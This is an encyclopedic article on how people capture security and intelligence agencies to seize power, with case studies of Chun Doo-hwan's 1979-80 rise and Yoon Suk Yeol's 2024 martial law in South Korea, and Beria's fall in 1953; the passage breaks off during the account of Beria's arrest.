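# Capture of a central security or intelligence body as a route to seizing power

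## What a security body is, and what it means to capture one

A security body is an organisation with special powers to investigate, watch or detain people, or to hold dangerous knowledge and tools, on behalf of a state or group of states. Familiar examples are secret police forces, domestic intelligence bureaus and military counterintelligence commands. An agency that keeps a country's nuclear weapons is also a security body, as would be one that controlled access to the most capable AI systems. A security body is captured when a person or small group gains effective control of it and uses it for their own ends instead of its mandate. The captor can then use its staff, files, legal authority and secrecy against the government that set it up.

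*Intelligence and the rationalization of domination* (2011), a survey of agencies that conduct political surveillance at home, finds that virtually every country had one by the late twentieth century and that they were much alike in structure and task. Liberal democracies usually founded theirs in an emergency and then kept them. Secret police are among the more violent of these agencies. Mehrl and Choulis (2023), in *Secret Police Organizations and State Repression*, define them as internal security agencies that use both violent policing and intelligence operations against political opponents, and that work autonomously from the rest of the security apparatus. They answer directly to the ruler, so an order passes through few people before officers carry it out.

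### Why states put these powers in one place

The reasons for combining intelligence files and arrest powers in one organisation are mostly practical. An investigator who has to ask one agency for a file and another for an arrest loses days, and each request tells more people that an investigation exists. A single organisation can go from a tip to an arrest in hours. It can also train and keep rare specialists, and secrets have fewer chances to leak when they aren't shared among several agencies.

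Lenin set up the Cheka, the first Soviet secret police, less than two months after the October Revolution, and it soon had the power to investigate, arrest, interrogate, try and execute. Thomson's *Watching the Watchers* recounts how the communist governments of Central and Eastern Europe copied the Soviet design after 1945. Their agencies were "one-stop shops" that combined domestic repression, foreign espionage and the hunt for foreign spies. These governments also had capable armies but doubted that conscripts would act against their own population, so the secret police were the domestic force they could rely on. In East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956, they turned to Soviet troops.

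Rulers, however, like to hear from more than one adviser and dislike giving any servant too much power, and *Intelligence and the rationalization of domination* counts this among the reasons agencies multiply. Dividing armed or investigative power among rivals, which political scientists call counterbalancing, may also increase repression. In data on non-democratic countries after the Second World War, Mehrl and Choulis found that secret police were associated with more physical repression where several rival security organisations existed, but not where the secret police had no rivals. They suggest that competing agencies need arrests to justify their budgets.

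### Bostrom's argument for preventive policing

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the strongest general case for concentrating such powers. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball, so that at some level of technology devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, no mechanism reliably solves the gravest problems between states, and human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death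 of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom illustrates the argument with nuclear weapons. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon and that no threat of punishment would stop them. In a world of eight billion, that is over eight thousand people. Secrecy would not hold for long either. If nuclear physics were banned, idle physicists would try to guess the reason, and some would guess correctly. Careless staff and spies would leak the rest, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery themselves. No government could collect all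 the glass and batteries. The remaining option is interception, which requires the state to watch people closely enough to stop an attack while someone is still preparing it.

Bostrom describes a possible system in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software flags suspicious behaviour, and officers review the footage and send police or a drone if they see a reason to. The system could cover the whole world for about $140 per person a year, which is less than 1 per cent of world output. But it would take many years to build, and an attack might come with only days or hours of warning. That is an argument for building the capacity early, even if the authorities then leave most of it switched off.

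The essay *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that continued technological development is not a given. The first objection is weaker than it seems, because if a weapon is destructive enough, a single willing user suffices. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people might lower this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. But nobody knows whether a weapon that cheap and that destructive is possible, and Bostrom says only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false. The case for building the system is therefore about as strong as the hypothesis is probable.

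Bostrom grants that better tools of social control could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government would be a single point of failure. If followers of a pernicious ideology or a special interest captured it, they might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Even a surveillance system kept on standby amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism", because somebody might activate it. Bostrom argues that the risk may be worth taking, and that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a panic. Technical safeguards, such as requiring several independent parties to consent before the system runs, might reduce the risk further.

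The argument supports only a power to suppress acts that nearly everyone abhors. That restriction is hard to build into the equipment. Cameras and response units that can find a bomb-maker can also find a journalist's source, and the people in charge decide which one to look for.

### Three routes to capture

The simplest way to capture a security body is for its own head, who already has lawful command, to turn it to personal use. This can end in what William Keller, who studied the American Federal Bureau of Investigation, called an "independent security state". *Intelligence and the rationalization of domination* summarises this as an agency whose own officials choose its enemies, which has no outside control, and whose goals may differ from those of elected leaders. At the other extreme, Keller put the "domestic intelligence bureau", which only gathers information, under published law.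 Keller thought an agency that was free of outside control but kept to passive information-gathering would be unstable and temporary, because staff with autonomy tend to take up more aggressive methods. People in political surveillance agencies have repeatedly come to see themselves as the true protectors of the nation, above whatever voters decide, so greed need not be the motive.

An outsider can also gain control of a security body's director. The outsider might be an adviser, a financier or a foreign patron who holds no post in the body, but whom the director obeys because of money, blackmail, loyalty or debt. This route is the hardest to detect because the organisation chart stays the same and every order carries the correct signature. Keller's scheme does not cover it, since it sorts agencies by their relation to the state and by their methods, and both can look normal while the director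 takes outside instructions. Bodies that run on personal ties are probably the most exposed, because their staff follow a person more than an office, and whoever wins over that person also gains the staff. Opsus, an Indonesian intelligence group, for example, was a loose network around one man, Ali Moertopo, and depended on patronage.

Finally, the head of government can turn the body on rivals. Keller's middle category, the "political police", comes closest to this. Such an agency responds readily to the executive, faces little restraint from the legislature or the courts, and pursues the government's adversaries aggressively. The chain of command is intact and the leader has the authority to give orders, but the purpose of the orders makes this capture. Thomson similarly distinguishes authoritarian from democratic agencies by whether they use surveillance and arrest in the name of a particular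 person, party or movement, or in the name of the state. The distinction is hard to apply in practice, because a president who wants a rival investigated will almost always describe the rival as a danger to the state.

Not all abuse of a security post is a bid for power. *Preventive Repression* (2018), a formal study of rulers and their security agents, separates agents who use their position to gain political influence at the ruler's expense from agents who merely enrich themselves. An officer who takes bribes from smugglers is corrupt and may weaken the regime by neglecting the job, but has not captured the security body. Corruption and capture overlap when someone else knows about the bribes and can use that knowledge to give the officer orders.

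### The four powers that make a body worth capturing

Legal authority to investigate and arrest comes first because it makes coercion look routine. A security body can make a legislator miss a vote by lawfully holding them for an hour that morning to check their papers. Bodies with such powers are also harder to control. *Intelligence and the rationalization of domination* argues that agencies that can act on their information, whether by law or because they have assumed the power, are much more likely than agencies that only collect it to expand their mission and escape supervision.

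Files on other powerful people give leverage without an open threat. An office computer administrator who has read the managing director's private messages need never mention them when asking for a raise, because it is enough that the director suspects. States have collected such material on a large scale. Mehrl and Choulis cite figures showing that the Romanian Securitate had 42,187 informers in 1951 and around 450,000 in 1989. The East German Stasi vetted all state personnel and had informants in the ministries, in the army and inside the Stasi itself. Someone who captures a body with such an archive gains information about the ministers, generals and judges who might otherwise object.

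The state also grants a security body secrecy to protect its operations, but this secrecy hides misconduct too, because outsiders cannot easily question what they do not know about. Similarly, an employee in an ordinary firm could hide improper expenses if claims marked "confidential" were paid without a receipt. Secrecy also distorts what rulers know, because they depend on their secret police for information about threats, and officers whose jobs depend on those threats have a reason to exaggerate them. Under Stalin, the Soviet secret police had to fill arrest quotas regardless of what the people they arrested had done.

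The last power is control of force or of technical tools. People who control armed units, telephone taps or weapons codes may have no say in how a country is run, but they can gain power when its leaders split and one faction needs what they control. During the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, Bostrom notes, the plotters at one point had all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases, the portable devices for authorising a launch. The coup still collapsed within days. Nuclear weapons were of little use for getting soldiers and crowds in Moscow to obey.

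### Coups, self-coups and the guardianship dilemma

A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by people inside the state, using force or the threat of it. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,161 coup events between 1945 and early 2026, of which 472 succeeded, 408 were failed attempts and 281 were conspiracies that never led to an attempt. In a self-coup, the leader already holds office and seizes powers the law does not give, for example by closing the legislature. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, verified 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022 and distinguished them from takeovers in which an incumbent gradually weakens the same institutions.

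Capture can lead to either, but it can also happen without them. Under the definition most scholars use, as set out in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a coup requires insiders to try to remove the incumbent executive completely. A security chief who frightens ministers into compliance for twenty years without removing anyone would appear in neither count. Coup statistics are therefore a poor measure of how common capture is.

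The underlying problem is the guardianship dilemma, in which a guard strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to threaten it. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, begin with Machiavelli's warning that mercenary captains are dangerous to their employer if they are good and ruinous if they are bad. A government can build the force it needs and accept the danger, or stay weak and exposed to everyone else. McMahon and Slantchev think this view is too simple, because whoever overthrows a government inherits its enemies, so a serious enemy can keep the guard loyal. In their account, the danger arises when the guard knows better than the ruler how serious the threat is. This is a concern with intelligence services because their job is to supply that knowledge.

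A guard can also betray a ruler by doing nothing. Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that soldiers may decline to put down an uprising, and that competent ones are tempted to do so because they often keep their positions under the next regime. Secret police usually have less to hope for from a new regime. Mehrl and Choulis describe recruits with poor prospects elsewhere, whose agency tends to fall with the regime, and infer that secret police may make a ruler safer from coups. This argument is reasonable for the rank and file but weaker for the chief, who has far more to gain from a change at the top. Rulers also have to choose whether to design their internal security forces to manage popular unrest or to defend against a coup, which the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens calls the coercive dilemma.

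Thomson calls this arrangement a "Faustian pact". Stalin managed it by killing two successive heads of the secret police, Genrikh Yagoda and Nikolai Yezhov. In China, Xi Jinping dealt with the same problem after 2012 by ousting Zhou Yongkang, who had overseen domestic security, and replacing the party committee Zhou had led with a commission that Xi himself led. Such measures protect a ruler from an overly powerful security chief, but they also leave fewer people able to refuse if the ruler tries to use the service against rivals.

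## South Korea: the military security command, 1979 to 1980 and 2024 to 2026

Park Chung-hee took power in South Korea through an army coup in 1961 and ruled until 1979. He had reason to expect other officers to try the same, and one of his protections was the Defense Security Command, a military intelligence agency that watched the armed forces for plots. Its commander, Major General Chun Doo-hwan, used it to take control of the army within seven weeks of Park's death and the presidency within ten months. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol tried to use the same agency, by then called the Defense Counterintelligence Command, against his political opponents, but the attempt failed overnight.

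### The command and its commander

The command dates from 1977. Its formal work was counterintelligence and investigating security breaches, but it also collected information on soldiers. *Defense ministry to dismantle counterintelligence command* (Bahk, 2026) notes that people in power often misused the command to gather information on political opponents. The command was not a combat force, so a commander who wanted to seize the state would need soldiers from elsewhere.

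Chun Doo-hwan graduated in 1955 with the eleventh class of the Korea Military Academy, the first to complete a full four-year course. Breen (2010), in *General Chun Doo-hwan took power in a coup*, writes that later graduates were strongly loyal to that class. Chun had also organised Hanahoe, a secret society of army officers. When he took over the Defense Security Command in March 1979, he became responsible for detecting conspiracies in the army while heading a private network within it.

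### How the killing of Park widened Chun's powers

In October 1979 Park expelled the opposition leader Kim Young-sam from the National Assembly, and large protests broke out in the southern cities of Pusan and Masan. Cha Chi-chol, Park's chief bodyguard, wanted to crush the protests by force, however many people died. Kim Jae-kyu, the director of the Korean Central Intelligence Agency (KCIA), later claimed to have advised against it. On 26 October, during a dinner with bitter arguments about the unrest, Kim Jae-kyu shot Park and Cha dead.

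Kim said that killing Park was the only way to prevent a massacre. West (1997), in *Martial Lawlessness*, a study of the later trials, notes that some people doubted this and pointed to Kim's hatred of Cha. A senior South Korean general, Lew Byong-hion, told the American commander in Seoul that Kim had feared losing his post for incompetence. The cable reporting that conversation is among the declassified papers in Wampler (2017), *How Do You Solve a Problem like (South) Korea?*

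Whatever the motive, the killing removed Chun's main competitors. The KCIA's director and some of his subordinates were in custody, and the chief bodyguard was dead. Of the organisations that had protected Park, only the Defense Security Command still had its leadership.

The prime minister, Choi Kyu-hah, became acting president and declared martial law everywhere except the island of Cheju. General Chung Seung-hwa, the army chief of staff, became martial law commander. Chun became head of the Joint Investigation Headquarters, the part of Chung's command responsible for finding out who was behind the assassination. By some accounts Chung appointed him, but K-Developedia, an online history of South Korean development, calls Chun "self-appointed".

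The new post extended Chun's reach beyond the army. On 27 October, one day after the killing, the American ambassador, William Gleysteen, reported in a cable that the Defense Security Command was already taking control of the KCIA's activities and preventing its officials from travelling abroad. *Jimmy Carter, the Assassination of Park Chung Hee, and the Pusan-Masan Uprising* (Shorrock 2022) treats the cable as an early sign that Chun was moving to take over the security apparatus. KCIA officials could not easily object, because their director had just murdered the president and anyone who resisted might look like an accomplice.

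Chun also brought Kim and seven others before a court martial, although their lawyers argued that a military court had no jurisdiction. On 6 November he announced the results of the investigation. As investigator, he had leverage even over his superior, Chung, who had been close by on the night of the killing. Kim had asked Chung afterwards to take charge of the situation. Chung refused, but Chun could reopen questions about the contact whenever he chose.

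### The night of 12 December 1979

Chung planned to move Chun to a post outside the capital, but as security chief, Chun had the means to learn of the plan in advance. Breen writes that Chun and his classmates received intelligence of it and rebelled before Chung could act.

On the evening of 12 December Chun asked Chung to come in for questioning about the assassination. When Chung refused, troops went to arrest him without Choi's prior approval, which the law required. Chung's guards resisted and a gun battle began. Chun's side seized other senior generals the same night.

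Officially, Chung was arrested on suspicion of conspiring with Park's killer. This was already doubtful, since Chun had announced his findings five weeks earlier. At the 1996 trial Park Jun-byung, a general on trial with Chun for the mutiny, testified that before ordering the arrest Chun had admitted finding no evidence against Chung. The testimony carries weight because it came from a co-defendant. Chun still insisted that the arrest was "legitimate and inevitable".

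The Defense Security Command gave Chun a legal pretext, but he relied on friends for soldiers. Roh Tae-woo, a classmate who commanded the Ninth Division, moved troops from the border with North Korea into Seoul. Two special forces brigades and two security groups stationed in the capital also took Chun's side. Some of the units were under the operational control of the Combined Forces Command, a joint headquarters under an American general, and their commanders moved them without notifying the command. By morning the rebels had occupied the defence ministry and army headquarters.

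### Where it could have failed

The first chance to stop Chun came in late November. General John Wickham, the American who led the Combined Forces Command, heard of "unrest" among senior officers from the academy's eleventh and twelfth classes and informed the defence minister, Ro Jae-hyun, and General Lew. Both men regarded it as rumour. Chun's Defense Security Command was responsible for checking such rumours, so Ro normally relied on Chun for information about disloyalty in the army. In McMahon and Slantchev's account of the guardianship dilemma, the danger arises from this kind of situation, in which the guard knows more than the ruler.

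Several people had the authority to act against the rebels that night. Choi could have declared Chung's arrest illegal, which would have forced officers to choose openly between the president and Chun, but he ratified it the next day. Yoon Sung-min, the deputy chief of staff, inherited command of the government's forces when the rebels took Chung, but hesitated to use them. When Hanahoe officers tried to win over Jang Tae-wan, who commanded the capital garrison, he threatened to come after them with tanks, but his own subordinates joined the rebels.

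Ro, the minister with authority over all of them, went to the American command bunker in Seoul. From there he and the chairman of the joint chiefs reached some units by radio and telephone. According to the United States Information Service's *United States Government Statement on the Events in Kwangju, Republic of Korea* (1989), Wickham urged the ministry to hold its loyal troops back until dawn so that army units would not clash, which he feared might lead North Korea to attack. But the rebels kept moving, and they refused to speak directly to American officials until they had control. The statement defends American conduct, so the US government had little reason to invent advice that probably helped Chun. When Ro returned to his post, he ordered the arrest of Chung rather than Chun.

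Weeks later, some officers still hoped to reverse the result. Lee's *US Expresses Concern Over Chun Doo-hwan's Power Consolidation* describes an American document of 1 February 1980 about a plot against Chun inside the army. A South Korean general had told the American embassy about the plot. The embassy disliked Chun's rise but thought another split in the army could do more harm than the first. It wanted all sides to know that the United States opposed a countercoup.

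### From the army to the presidency

After 12 December Choi was still president and the cabinet still met. Gleysteen called the night "a coup in all but name" and wrote that only a "flabby façade" of civilian constitutional government remained. That night's events might not count as a coup under the scholarly definition that requires insiders to try to remove the executive. West describes the period from October 1979 to May 1980 as a "creeping coup", which fits the events better because Chun took control of the organisations that could stop him before he took the presidency.

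The façade was useful to Chun. On 14 December he told Gleysteen that the fighting had resulted accidentally from a legitimate investigation, that he had no personal ambitions and that he supported Choi's liberalisation programme. Gleysteen had already concluded that Choi's government would probably never control the army. American officials saw few ways to apply pressure, since threatening to withdraw military support might encourage North Korea and economic sanctions might cause unrest. President Jimmy Carter wrote to Choi that he was "deeply distressed". Wickham refused to meet Chun for two months.

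Meanwhile, Chun's group secured the army. A court martial sentenced Chung to ten years in prison in March 1980, and generals who criticised the mutiny lost their posts. Documents described in Asia Economy's *"Chun Doo-hwan Bought Loyalty with Money"* indicate that the group also spent large sums to restore officers' loyalty.

On 14 April 1980 Chun became acting director of the KCIA while keeping his military command. West calls the appointment illegal, and Breen writes that Chun appointed himself. Chun had supervised parts of the KCIA since October, but now he controlled its whole staff and its work among civilians. He now ran both main intelligence services, so no other agency was in a position to warn Choi about him. The United States postponed its annual defence meeting with South Korea in protest, with no visible effect.

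Prosecutors later alleged that Chun's group had drawn up a plan in March, code-named "Operation K", to widen martial law, detain political leaders and dissolve the National Assembly. Chun denied that the plan existed. The Library of Congress' *General Chun Doo Hwan* infers from the speed and method of what followed that it was planned in advance.

Student protests grew in May, and on 15 May as many as 100,000 people marched in central Seoul to demand an end to martial law and the dismissal of Chun. Two days later Chun told the cabinet that he was taking over, and martial law was extended to the whole country at 12:01 a.m. on 18 May. The extension added only the island of Cheju to the area under martial law, but the army also closed the National Assembly and the universities, banned political activity and imposed censorship before publication. It arrested both the opposition leader Kim Dae-jung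 and the ruling party's leader, Kim Jong-pil, a veteran of Park's coup who had just joined the calls to end martial law. Chun was removing potential rivals from both camps. The justification was security, but the American government later said that it had no information of a planned North Korean attack at any point in the crisis and did not think the unrest serious enough for full martial law.

Special forces sent to suppress student protests in the city of Gwangju beat and bayoneted demonstrators, and residents drove them out. Troops retook the city on 27 May. The Korea Times' *Key moments from the life of Chun Doo-hwan* gives government figures of more than 200 dead and 1,800 wounded. At his trial, Chun argued that the head of the Defense Security Command had no control over the soldiers in Gwangju. This was correct under the formal chain of command, but by then the formal chain revealed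 little about who ran the army. Choi resigned in August, and Chun succeeded him. Chun stayed in office until 1988, when Roh Tae-woo took over.

### The judgments of 1996 and 1997

Prosecutors at first declined to bring charges over the coup. In December 1995, the National Assembly passed a special law so that time limits would not bar prosecution. Critics called the law retroactive, but the Constitutional Court upheld it, as Lee recounts in *The Korean Constitutional Court and Kwangju Massacre*. Sixteen former generals went on trial in March 1996.

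Chun's lawyers argued that Choi's ratification of Chung's arrest on the following day was legally sufficient. If courts accepted this, an officer who controlled a security body could arrest his superiors without authority, surround the president with troops and then obtain the missing signature. The prosecution maintained that approval had to come first, and that Chun had intimidated Choi into stepping aside in August 1980. Chun replied, "Choi is still alive and you may ask him." The court summoned Choi, but he refused to appear, saying that he owed it to future presidents not to testify about official duties. He never said in court whether he had acted freely.

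The court convicted Chun in August 1996 of insurrection, treason and corruption and sentenced him to death. The Korea Herald's *Sentenced to death and prison but ultimately walking free* reports that an appeals court reduced Chun's sentence to life imprisonment and gave Roh seventeen and a half years, and that both men later received pardons. The Supreme Court of Korea's *Supreme Court Decision 96Do3376* (1997) held that making state institutions unable to function properly for some time is enough for insurrection, even if they are not permanently abolished.

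### The successor body and the martial law of December 2024

The command survived democratisation. After a scandal in the early 1990s over the surveillance of civilians, liberal governments reformed it, and in 2018 President Moon Jae-in's administration reduced it to a Defense Security Support Command. Yoon's government restored its powers in 2022 and renamed it the Defense Counterintelligence Command. *South Korea’s Defence Counterintelligence Command to disband after 49 years* (Hwang, 2026) reports a claim by Park Sun-won, a legislator of the ruling Democratic Party, that the command under Yoon had reinstated 12 of the 47 functions that earlier reforms had abolished. One of the 12 was collecting intelligence for planned internal investigations.

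Park was secretary of his party's inquiry into the martial law, which had targeted the party's leader, so the exact count needs support from a disinterested source. The command certainly regained powers in 2022. The defence ministry itself found in 2026 that it still had to abolish the monitoring of soldiers' opinions and conduct.

Yoon declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, citing election fraud among his reasons. The command sent personnel to the National Election Commission to investigate fraud allegations raised by far-right groups, and it supported plans to detain politicians. Investigators have also looked into reports that it drafted plans for a joint investigation headquarters under martial law and sought arrangements with other agencies in advance. Chun had used such a headquarters to take control of the KCIA.

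The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) reports that the Seoul Central District Court convicted the command's former chief, Lieutenant General Yeo In-hyung, of attempting to arrest politicians, including Lee Jae-myung, then opposition leader and now president. The court found that Yeo knew the purpose was illegal, because he had met Yoon and the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, beforehand.

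Chun had captured the command from within, as its head. In 2024 Yoon, the head of government, directed it against his rivals and its chief went along, so the attempt was a self-coup. The conspirators also started from a weaker position than Chun, who had a president's murder to investigate and martial law already in force, whereas Yoon had to create an emergency. An appeals court found in December 2026 that Yoon had approved drone flights into North Korea to provoke a reaction and create the conditions for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026).

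Kim Yong-hyun gave the names of about 40 agents from a military intelligence unit to its former commander, who was by then a civilian. Xinhua's *S. Korea's ex-defense minister sentenced to 3 years in prison* (2026) reports that the purpose was to set up an investigative unit under martial law. In this small case, an outsider gained influence over a security body through someone with lawful access.

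The plan failed because parliament could still meet, whereas in May 1980 the army had closed the assembly at the start. Hürriyet Daily News' *Ex-minister in S Korea jailed for martial law fiasco role* reports that lawmakers hurried to the assembly building and voted down martial law in an emergency session, and that it lasted only about six hours. The troops in the parliament compound and at the election commission withdrew soon after the vote.

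The former head of the civilian intelligence service also received a prison term, which an appeals court increased to two and a half years, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court increases ex-spy chief's sentence to 2 1/2 years* (2026). The main sentences by early December 2026 were as follows:

| Person | Post in December 2024 | Martial law and related charges | Drone flights (on appeal) |
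|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon Suk Yeol | President | Life for insurrection (February 2026; appeal pending in September) | 23 years |
| Kim Yong-hyun | Defence minister | 30 years for insurrection (February 2026); 3 years for leaking agents' names (June 2026) | 23 years |
| Yeo In-hyung | Head of the Defense Counterintelligence Command | 18 years (September 2026) | 10 years |
| Four other commanders | Army chief of staff; heads of the capital defence, special warfare and defence intelligence commands | 9 to 15 years (September 2026) | None |
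| Cho Tae-yong | Director of the National Intelligence Service | 2½ years on appeal (August 2026) | None |

### The dissolution of the command

In December 2025 the defence ministry removed 181 people from the command and returned them to their original services. In January 2026 a committee of civilians and officers recommended that the ministry dissolve the command. Asia Economy's *Dissolution of Defense Counterintelligence Command That Led 12·3 Martial Law* reports that the committee's chairman, Hong Hyun-ik, argued that counterintelligence agencies in most advanced countries have no investigative powers. The ministry announced its final plan on 10 June, and a new counterintelligence body came into being on 31 July.

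The division of work is now in place. *Defense ministry launches new counterintelligence headquarters* (Bahk, 2026) describes a Defense Counterintelligence Headquarters that handles foreign spying, terrorism and the protection of military technology. A Defense Security Support Group inspects large units and investigates security incidents, while a new group inside the ministry's existing investigation headquarters takes espionage and leak cases. The June plan assigned wartime joint investigations to the ministry's investigators, so the counterintelligence chief should no longer receive the post that Chun held in 1979. The plan abolished general intelligence-gathering on soldiers and provided for an outside inspector general, a compliance committee of civilian experts and regular reports to the National Assembly.

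Critics raised two objections when the committee published its proposal. One security expert told Hwang that counterintelligence, security and investigation work as a single system, and that repeated handovers between agencies could delay work against North Korean agents. This is a real drawback, and it is why states combine these powers. A military official doubted that the change would make much practical difference, because the separate agencies would still report to a single official under the defence minister. The events of 2024 partly support this objection, since the defence minister was one of the conspirators. After the split, a future minister would need the cooperation of several chiefs instead of one, but all of them would still be under the minister's authority.

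The reform may also be easy to undo. The committee asked for the new headquarters to be based on legislation, but it is based on a presidential decree, which a later president can replace without a vote in parliament. Moon's 2018 reduction of the command lasted four years.

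## The Soviet Union: Beria's failure in 1953

Lavrentiy Beria ran Stalin's secret police from 1938 to 1945 and later oversaw the Soviet atomic project. When Stalin died on 5 March 1953, Beria regained direct command of the police and state security. Less than four months later, army officers arrested him during a meeting in the Kremlin, and he was dead by the end of the year. The Soviet army defeated him even though his agency had its own troops and was much larger than the one Chun had used to win control of South Korea's army.

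### What Beria controlled

The Soviet leaders divided up the main posts while Stalin was still alive. On the evening of 5 March, the Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union (CPSU) met with the government and the heads of the legislature and approved a prepared list in forty minutes. The CPSU Central Committee's *CPSU CC Protocol, 'Record of Proceedings of the Joint Meeting'* (1953) shows that Georgy Malenkov became premier and Beria one of his four first deputies. Beria also took charge of the Ministry of Internal Affairs (MVD), which absorbed the Ministry of State Security. Nikolai Bulganin became minister of war. Nikita Khrushchev gave up the leadership of the Moscow party to work in the Central Committee, and few people thought he could win the succession.

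The new MVD combined the secret police, the ordinary police and a large body of troops. Knight (1993) writes in *Beria* that two MVD divisions trained to deal with unrest were based in Moscow, and that MVD troops guarded the Kremlin. The men who protected the other leaders therefore took their orders from Beria. The ministry also held compromising files on senior officials and could listen to their conversations. Beria put his own people in the important posts, and on 16 March he gave Khrushchev a list of 82 appointments to confirm. He arranged to transfer the construction units and most of the labour camps to other ministries, but kept the special camps for political prisoners.

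Beria also chaired the committee in charge of the atomic project, which had tested its first bomb in 1949. The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled that Malenkov knew nothing about the work on thermonuclear weapons until after Beria's arrest. Torigian, in *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion*, cites the historian David Holloway on the leaders' anxiety that Beria might use an atomic bomb in a coup, or threaten to.

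Beria did not control the regular army, although the commander of the Moscow Military District, Pavel Artemyev, was a former secret police officer sympathetic to him.

### Why his colleagues came to fear him

Beria spent his first weeks undoing some of Stalin's policies. He proposed an amnesty that freed about a million prisoners, and he banned torture. On 4 April the MVD announced that investigators had extracted false confessions in the Doctors' Plot, a supposed conspiracy among leading physicians. The public welcomed these reforms, but Beria's popularity made his colleagues more nervous. Lazar Kaganovich, another first deputy premier, later accused him of discrediting Stalin to "clear a path for himself".

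Beria's colleagues mostly agreed with him on policy. The historian Mark Kramer, whom Torigian quotes, attributes the struggle "mainly to personal ambitions rather than fundamental policy differences". For example, the Presidium, the party's ruling committee, supported Beria's memoranda on Lithuania and Ukraine. In the Lithuanian one, written in May, he reported that the state had killed, arrested or exiled 270,000 Lithuanians between 1944 and 1952, a tenth of the population, and called for more Lithuanians in leading posts. He made similar proposals for Ukraine, and Khrushchev wrote a similar memorandum about Latvia.

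The leaders objected to how Beria got his information. The MVD's chief in Ukraine had ordered the head of its Lvov office to collect data on the ethnic origins of local party officials. The Lvov head found the order so unusual that he told the regional party chief. Beria's report on western Ukraine then led to the dismissal of the republic's party leader. The MVD was supposed to answer to the party, but Beria was using it to gather evidence against party officials.

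The files and microphones worried them even more. Beria had arrested Mikhail Ryumin, a former head of investigations who could make accusations against both Malenkov and Khrushchev. Malenkov's notes for the meeting of 26 June include the complaint that "comrades are unsure of who is listening to whom". Bulganin later said that the Presidium had confiscated recordings of five leaders from Beria, who denied ordering any eavesdropping on them. Malenkov and Khrushchev had been afraid to talk in Malenkov's home, but they acknowledged in 1957 that nobody had been listening there. Pavel Sudoplatov, an MVD officer, recalled that Beria had once ignored embarrassing material about Malenkov. Sudoplatov's account is friendly to his old chief, but the leaders had reason to be afraid whether or not Beria meant to use the information he held.

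### A conspiracy under surveillance

By most accounts, including his own, Khrushchev organised the plot. He had approached Bulganin while Stalin was dying, but he also needed Malenkov, who was premier and Beria's closest ally. When Beria proposed building holiday houses for the leaders on the Black Sea, Khrushchev told Malenkov that it was a trap, because builders would have to evict local people and the scandal would force Malenkov to resign. Khrushchev also persuaded him to put questions on the Presidium's agenda that Beria would lose, which showed Malenkov that a majority could defeat Beria.

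A crisis in East Germany helped the plotters. About 500,000 people had fled to the West in two years, and in late May the Soviet leaders decided to slow the building of socialism there. Bulganin opposed Beria in the discussion. In the CPSU Central Committee's *Transcript of the CPSU CC Plenum Meetings Regarding Beria’s Views* (1953), Bulganin recounts that the next day Beria told him, "we'll have to remove certain ministers". The remark alarmed Anastas Mikoyan, a Presidium member who otherwise wanted to keep Beria in the leadership. On 17 June Soviet tanks crushed an uprising in East Germany, and Beria's colleagues blamed him for it.

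The plotters told each person only as much as seemed safe. Khrushchev went to sound out Kliment Voroshilov, who began praising Beria so loudly that Khrushchev kept the plan to himself. Mikoyan said he had agreed only to move Beria to the oil industry, which was also what Malenkov's draft speech proposed. Khrushchev and Malenkov stayed on friendly terms with Beria. On 25 June the three men went home in one car, and Khrushchev shook Beria's hand warmly.

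Under party rules, the Presidium could have asked the Central Committee to dismiss Beria. But his guards would have been in the next room during the discussion, and Khrushchev says in Time's *Khrushchev* that "Beria could easily order them to arrest us all". The plotters needed armed men from outside the MVD, so they turned to the army. Many officers resented the secret police, which had killed much of the high command in the 1930s, and Marshal Georgy Zhukov, a deputy war minister, believed Beria had once wanted him arrested. Even so, one marshal refused to take part.

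### The arrest of 26 June

At nine in the morning on 26 June, Khrushchev telephoned Kirill Moskalenko, the commander of Moscow's air defences, whom he knew well from the war. Moskalenko brought four trusted officers to the defence ministry, where Bulganin told them they were to arrest Beria and asked for more men. Moskalenko suggested Zhukov and several others. These men had not had time to fetch weapons, so Bulganin lent his pistol to Leonid Brezhnev, the future Soviet leader. At eleven the group entered the Kremlin in two official cars whose darkened windows hid them from the MVD guards. They waited outside Malenkov's office.

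The official record of the meeting is missing, and the participants' accounts conflict. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he proposed dismissing Beria, and that Malenkov panicked and pressed a secret button to call the officers before anyone had voted. But Khrushchev told an adviser that everyone had voted and that he ordered the arrest himself. Malenkov's former assistant claimed that Malenkov had forced Khrushchev and Bulganin to take part. The officers agreed that some Presidium members had not expected the arrest. Several jumped from their seats, and Zhukov thought they suspected a military coup.

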